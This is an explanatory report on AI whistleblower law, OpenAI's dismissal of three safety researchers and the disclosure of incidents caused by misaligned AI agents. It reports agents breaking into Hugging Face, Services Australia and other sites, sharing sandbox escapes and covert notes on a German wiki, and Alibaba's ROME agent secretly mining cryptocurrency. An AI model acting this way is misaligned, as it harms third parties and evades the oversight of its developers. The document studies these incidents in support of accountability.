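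Five days is not long to hire and train more drivers, but Uber could presumably have kept its cars off public roads while it considered the email. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule covers only automatic alerts, and its policy on raising concerns sets no comparable deadline for acting on an engineer's email.

Miller was about to leave for another job and so probably had less to lose than most employees. The public learned of the email only that December, when The Information, a technology news site, published it.

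### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The Institute for Law & AI quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

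The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

Companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI dropped the exit terms that had threatened Kokotajlo's shares and published its first policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke federal rules, and five senators wrote to Sam Altman about them. AIWI credits the affair with influencing California's law and a bill in Congress.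 The demand for protecting people who go public has made the least progress.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives its main protection to "covered employees", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this definition probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, though a court might read it more narrowly.

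A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's own rules for AI developers, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

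- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. They may report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include the press.

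Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the relevant section as reproduced on FindLaw. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in a report.

The quarterly rule would partly fix the problem that OpenAI's directors hear mainly what managers choose to tell them. But it is slow, and a report made in late May about the message board could lawfully have reached them after the break-in. People also need only good faith to use the channel, while the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section of the law if the company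 identified and punished them.

An employee who goes to court has fairly strong remedies. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee because employers rarely admit to retaliation. A judge can grant temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. A successful employee can also recover legal fees.

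State fines are much weaker. The institute notes that they are capped at $10,000 per violation, while a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

### Lawful dangers and contractors

The July 2026 incident shows how much SB 53 leaves out. The agents carried out a cyberattack and arguably evaded OpenAI's control, both of which are kinds of conduct the law lists. But an engineer who saw them leaving notes for each other in May would have struggled to show reasonable cause to fear 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The institute points out that, read literally, the law would not protect an engineer who warned of 49 deaths.

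An employee in that position would instead need a legal violation to report. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports one to the government or a superior, and this now includes violations of SB 53. For instance, if a large developer misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risks, the law would protect an employee who told the attorney general. It would probably not be illegal for agents to quietly use a package server as a message board.

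Both Californian laws protect only employees, so they don't cover the outside contractors that AI companies often hire to test their models. Suppose someone at Irregular, the firm that supplied Anthropic's hacking exercises, had warned early on that Claude was attacking real companies. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from ending Irregular's contract in response. Sayidali and colleagues add that a company can cut off an outside tester's access to its models.

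OpenAI extends its internal policy to contractors, though it generally asks them to take concerns that do not involve OpenAI employees to their primary employer first. Such a policy offers less secure protection than a law. AIWI warns that internal policies usually give workers no rights they can enforce in court.

### Europe's rules and channel

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and volunteers alongside employees. According to the appendix, the law may also protect someone who goes public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or when the company or the authorities failed to act in time on an earlier report.

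People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report directly to the EU's AI Office through an online tool that lets them stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions. They may write in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and provides feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

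Until 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act. That protection still depends on having a contract under EU law, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool but would have to rely mainly on the office to keep their identity secret.

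European law does not fully protect people who report dangerous but lawful activities either. AIWI says the tool accepts reports about activities that could endanger health or public trust, whether or not they break the AI Act. But the directive mainly covers breaches of EU law, so someone who reports a harmful activity that doesn't break EU law may have less protection than the tool's broad scope suggests.

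### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further than SB 53. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring 50 casualties. An engineer worried about the message board would have had a decent chance of qualifying, although even under this test the danger would have been hard to specify in May.

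Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the bill covers independent contractors, whereas Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement in a later version. An employee who proved retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, and by June 2026 it had not advanced further. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. Neither version had become law by August. If Congress does not pass the original bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

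Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but want Congress to deal more directly with the pressure employees face before they speak up. The proposals would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one, and many would not know that it was unenforceable. The SEC already treats using such agreements to silence potential whistleblowers as a violation in itself, and one recent case ended in an $18 million penalty. It is also unclear whether the bills would stop a company from taking back shares that a departing employee had earned. Given Kokotajlo's experience, this seems too important to leave to the courts.

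### How the companies' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, scores companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10. It considers 29 features, such as anonymous channels and deadlines for replies, and uses public documents and the companies' survey answers. The late 2025 scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

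| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The full policy | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code of conduct | A code of conduct and a harassment policy |
| Score, late 2025 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Score, July 2026 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| A notable weakness | No formal investigation of AI safety concerns | No published deadline for replies | Outsiders cannot check the full policy | It enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |

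The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. Correcting this score would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Meta's large improvement may partly reflect the institute having more information about it. The institute gives zero for any feature it has no information about, and its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists no survey answers from Meta, which did answer in 2026.

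AIWI judged OpenAI's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy did not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, but OpenAI may provide both in practice.

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. A separate internal policy deals with other wrongdoing. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that executive. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels.

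Meta told the institute that it was developing a confidential process for reporting catastrophic risks from AI. Staff deciding whether to report concerns may give more weight to the company's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir criticising it. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book, with fines of $50,000 for each breach.

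None of the four companies scored anything for measuring how well its channel works, for example by tracking how often people who use it suffer retaliation.

### How often retaliation follows

No study appears to have measured how often AI engineers suffer retaliation for raising concerns. The figures campaigners cite come mostly from US whistleblowing cases in other industries. AIWI reports that in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported the problem internally. It also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who had first reported internally.

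The second figure means that 95% of retaliation victims had reported internally first, not that 95% of people who report internally suffer retaliation. If most people start inside their company, most victims will have done so too. The two figures are not a reliable basis for comparing risk, because the first counts successful whistleblowers and the second counts victims of retaliation. Taken together, they might suggest that people who report internally first face about six times the risk of those who go straight to the SEC. Some difference would not be surprising, since a company can hardly punish someone for a report it never learns about.

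The SEC figures are no better as evidence on whether internal reporting works, because they mostly leave out the cases where it does. An employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to contact the SEC.

Two cases show how hard it is to establish why a company dismissed someone who raised concerns. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026. According to a law firm's blog post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, xAI dismissed Kim days before a planned presentation of safety findings to its leaders. No court has ruled on the claim.

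### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what employees disclose. If someone at OpenAI had told a reporter about the Artifactory flaw before JFrog could fix it, criminals could have used it against other companies. A competitor could copy valuable training methods from a leaked document. A single engineer may see only part of an incident and misinterpret it. Colleagues who expect leaks may stop writing down their doubts. When OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, it said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It was responding to a letter published the day before, in which the researchers warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

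These are decent arguments against giving every concerned engineer a right to go to the press, but weaker ones against protecting reports to regulators, who can receive information without publishing it. Yet The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, however, which suggests that its objections depend on how a law is written.

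Trade secrets are an even weaker reason for companies to hide their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish these policies in 2025, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

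## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its outside inquiry. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny sharing its secrets with outsiders and believe they lost their jobs for putting safety first.

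### The leak investigation

The dispute began over how models should reason. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and investigators relied on this text to work out what the July agents were doing. By the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss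 it with him.

Greenblatt was also one of METR's investigators, so he was examining OpenAI's records while campaigning on a subject close to its most valuable secrets. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of METR's work was already causing friction. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access.

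On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company was looking for a leaker. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the security team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information.

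OpenAI had some reason to be nervous. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, around the same time, the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Two days earlier, its president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord, which included a promise of outside auditors. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) emphasised this timing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They campaign for AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but the timing was awkward for OpenAI.

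### The reasons the researchers say they heard

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He later told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his using "unsanctioned channels". Both he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.

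Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it immediately and did not share its contents.

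### The letter of 8 October

The three published their letter on X on 8 October, the day after the Journal reported its contents. They addressed it to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

They wrote that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Before that, they said, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim to have acted "within the working norms of the time". They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and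 top executives.

It is hard to judge how widespread the fear was. The researchers presumably heard from colleagues who trusted them, and those colleagues may not be typical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Their silence could reflect fear, but people are often reluctant to discuss why a colleague lost their job.

The letter made three main recommendations. OpenAI should keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it. It should preserve people's ability to monitor how advanced models reason. It should also keep supporting open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

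The second recommendation is important for investigating unauthorised actions. If a model wrote down much less of its reasoning, a company might still see that the model had broken into a server but struggle to find out why.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

### OpenAI's reply

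OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October, saying a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It declined to give details, saying it generally kept employment matters private.

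OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said this whether or not it meant it. Later that month, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The pilot is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared an immediate break with METR, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

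### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides accept that Korbak worked with METR, that staff used Signal, and that Wang still had access to an executive's email. They disagree about whether any of this was misconduct and why OpenAI acted on it.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and leaders knew about it | It included mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures |
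| Confidential information | They never shared it outside the company | They broke the rules on handling it more than once |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Why OpenAI dismissed them | The stated reasons were a pretext | It had lost trust in them, and their safety concerns played no part |

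Some of these claims could be true at the same time. A researcher who discusses sensitive information on an unapproved app could put it at risk without disclosing it to anyone unauthorised. Balesni may have believed that he had removed everything confidential from the proposal, while a security officer might have judged some of the remaining material confidential.

OpenAI may also have had a better reason to object to disappearing messages than it has given publicly. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant communications about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If Korbak and Greenblatt discussed the inquiry on Signal after that, automatic deletion could have destroyed records OpenAI needed to keep. But a company worried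 about this would normally tell its staff which app to use, and it is not clear that OpenAI did.

Outsiders cannot check what the security team found or what the deleted messages contained. Those messages might have supported OpenAI's suspicions or cleared the researchers, so both sides lost possible evidence. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who broke the same rules but had never criticised its approach to safety.

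There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang was one of more than 1,300 people who signed a public call to slow AI development. Many signatories worked at other companies, but if OpenAI were simply punishing dissent, it would have had plenty of other people to dismiss. Korbak and Balesni stood out for how closely they worked with outside investigators.

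OpenAI had earlier dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also taken concerns about OpenAI's security to the board. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* reports his claim that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. If his account is accurate, OpenAI has used a disclosure offence before to remove someone whose warnings were unwelcome.

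Balesni has suggested a less sinister possibility, saying part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That seems at least as plausible as a plan to silence critics. Retaliation remains unproven, but OpenAI has not made a convincing public case for the dismissals either.

### When talking to investigators is part of the job

An employee assigned to help investigators has to explain the company's systems as well as hand over files. Someone who knows them well can often quickly clear up a mistake like METR's over "PHASEONE". But explaining why a model behaved as it did may involve explaining how the company trained or designed it.

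OpenAI could cut non-public information from METR's report, so it must have expected the investigators to see some. Sharing such information with them could therefore not always have been wrong, but it was hard for someone in Korbak's position to know which information they could share and through which channel.

If the limits are vague, an employee risks dismissal by answering investigators fully but almost nothing by saying little. Investigators could then learn less even if their formal access stayed the same. After the Journal's investigation, Wang similarly said that employees might be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on.

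A company still needs confidentiality, and an outsider with a good reason to see one document does not need to see them all. OpenAI also must be able to dismiss people who leak, including people who work on safety. If helping investigators protected an employee from all discipline, companies would probably let fewer employees help.

Written terms could have settled much of this before the inquiry began. They could have listed what Korbak was allowed to share, required him to use a channel that kept records, and named someone to rule on doubtful cases within a day. They could also have protected employees from punishment for honest mistakes they reported promptly. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it has not publicly identified the ones the researchers broke.

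Anthropic announced a version of this in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told employees to share information with METR staff except in listed categories, which include model architectures (the designs of its models). Employees can check a list like this before speaking. But a model's architecture may determine how much of its reasoning people can read, so the rule would restrict discussion of the risk that worried the three researchers.

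An employee who answers METR's questions may have no whistleblower protection, even when the company invited METR in. California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among those an employee may report to. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) said the company's policy protected employees who went to government agencies.

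An independent review could have helped once OpenAI suspected a breach. A retired judge or an outside lawyer reporting to the Safety and Security Committee could have examined the evidence in private while the researchers were on paid leave. They could have checked whether the rules existed in writing at the time, and whether OpenAI had treated other people who broke them the same way. Korbak and the company's safety leadership had disagreed about METR's access, so a decision by someone outside that disagreement would have been easier to trust.

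OpenAI could also have given each researcher written reasons for the dismissal. Its wish to keep employment matters private is a fair argument against publishing those reasons, but not against giving them to the researchers.

### Lawmakers and California's lawsuit

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety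 information, and gave him until 13 November to answer their questions.

The lawmakers' letter also alleged, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. If this is right, some of OpenAI's leaders knew about the weak monitoring well before July, even if they had not heard about the agents' message board. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

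The state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI in August to protect its employees from retaliation. On 16 November, California sued the company over the July incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the company had been transparent about its incidents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

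A claim about internal culture gives California a reason to ask how OpenAI treated employees who objected. If the case reaches the stage where the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, it could reveal evidence about the dismissals that neither side has published.

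## Telling the people affected and the public

In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had been transparent about its incidents. Four dates help to check a claim like this: when the AI system acted, when its developer found out, when the developer told the affected party, and when the public learned of it. A company may find an incident late because its monitoring is poor, but once it knows, any delay in telling others is mostly its choice.

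| Case | The act | Developer found out | Affected party told | Public learned | Discovery to notice | Discovery to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Same day | 1 day |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May 2026 | Apparently by 21 June | No public date | 4 September | Unknown | About 75 days |
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September | Nearly 4 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
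| Hacking exercises (Anthropic) | From about April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation | 30 July | 3 days | 6 days |
| ROME agent (Alibaba) | No public date | No public date | No known outside victim | 31 December 2025 | Does not apply | Unknown |

OpenAI acted fastest in the Hugging Face case. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials on the same day it linked its models to the breach, and announced its own role a day later. It still knew rather little about what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI did not specify what data the agents had reached, and that its account of how they got in differed from Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

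Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay anonymous for long. OpenAI was much slower to disclose the two cases where nobody was publicly looking for a culprit.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. According to Willison's timeline, a human moderator was cleaning up the spam by 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways to escape their sandboxes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

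Somebody at OpenAI seems to have noticed in June. Visitors from the company's network in San Francisco first browsed the wiki the way a person would on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This evidence is circumstantial, but Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks.

The public learned about the episode from outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Within a week, researchers had found at least a dozen more sites that the agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Blumenthal complained to Sam Altman that the agents' campaign was "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed.

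OpenAI had passed up an obvious opportunity to mention the wiki on 26 August. In its summary of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explained that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in "some external system", and illustrated this with a made-up web address, although it had probably known about the wiki for two months by then.

### Misalignment as a research subject

OpenAI said it had handled security incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, through an incident response process, but had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to write up in publications such as system cards. It saw the wiki as another instance of behaviour it had already described in its research on internal coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

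This is a believable description of how the company worked, but a weak justification. People writing a research paper about a model have no particular reason to contact someone whose website it has damaged. The wiki's moderator could not have learned from a system card who was filling the site with pages or how to stop it. The agents were also exchanging sandbox escapes, which OpenAI's own security team would surely have wanted to know about.

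Alibaba disclosed an even more alarming incident in a research paper, and few people noticed at first. *Let It Flow* (2025), which is about training an agent called ROME, describes an urgent early-morning meeting after a firewall flagged activity on the company's training servers. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When they compared the firewall's records with those of the training runs, they found that the agent had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

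The account takes up a small part of a long technical paper and drew wide attention only in March 2026, about two months after publication. Alibaba's researchers deserve some credit for publishing it without any apparent outside pressure. They may have had nobody to notify, since the processors belonged to Alibaba. But the researchers did not date the episode, so outsiders cannot tell how long the company had known about it when the paper came out.

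### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI's explanation about research does not apply to its Australian case, which was plainly a security breach. Services Australia runs the country's welfare payments and Medicare, its public health insurance. On 18 June, an OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble, it got into a non-public part of the agency's Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

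After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched older records for other victims and discovered in mid-August that its agents had breached Australian government websites. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. OpenAI said it had needed time to investigate so that it could give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

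OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email, signed "Best, OpenAI Security Team", to a public address. Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026), citing Guardian Australia, reports that the inbox received a lot of spam and that staff checked it only once a day. The agency passed the message to the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later.

The email does not look as if it took nearly four weeks to prepare. In it, OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security team and to provide evidence "as available", an offer it could have made in August. The email, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability". Security researchers use this wording to report bugs in other people's software. It is a bad way to admit that one's own system has broken in, because a busy reader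 may mistake the message for a routine bug report.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for roughly 58 of those days, then investigated for about 26 before telling anyone in Australia. The Australian government was largely responsible for the other 13 days, which passed after OpenAI's email arrived.

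OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also covered the company's agents' activity on three other Australian government sites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

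Some evidence suggests the company meant it. The week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. By then, Albanese had also said that OpenAI was cooperating constructively and openly.

### Whom OpenAI decided to notify

OpenAI published its criteria for notifying outsiders on 25 September, on a page called *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It said it was starting with two kinds of case:

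- its models may have got past another organisation's security, or made an online service slow or unreachable
- misalignment had negatively affected a third party's website or service

The second kind covers what happened to the wiki, which OpenAI now calls "agent spam". MeriTalk reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by then, including governments and universities. The number passed 100 within a day or so.

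TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review to find these cases covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine them. The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find a breach from June, but it doesn't explain why the company waited until September to report it.

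OpenAI also sends notices when it cannot tell whether an agent was entitled to see something. This is sensible because often only the recipient knows. For instance, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. OpenAI said the policies of the agency that ran the system determined whether the information should have been accessible.

The criteria don't cover failed attacks. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls while collecting statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said this case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That describes the statistics the agents downloaded, but not their attempts to get past the controls. The institute would presumably have wanted to know what the agents tried, since another attacker might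 try the same thing and succeed.

The criteria are about websites and services, but some of those affected may be individuals. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI had removed user images from hosting sites. A notice to a hosting site would not by itself reach the users whose images were on it.

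In the United States, the agencies OpenAI notified mostly played the matter down. Besides the replies from the SEC and the Commerce Department, Conger and colleagues quote an Education Department spokesperson who said reviews had found "no evidence of any impact" on its website or databases. The Chicago mayor's office said OpenAI had told the city that its technology had taken publicly available information from a municipal site.

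Some of these notices probably concerned minor incidents. In the SEC episode, for example, agents shared the commission's public data on an online forum, which Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses as "nothing". A hundred notices in the same tone would make it harder for recipients to recognise the few that need same-day attention. OpenAI could help by stating each incident's severity in the first line.

Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and said it was prioritising cases by severity. That is reasonable for a large backlog, but it means the Medicare breach should have been among the first cases handled, because it was one of the more serious ones OpenAI had found.

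### Letting the victim decide what the public hears

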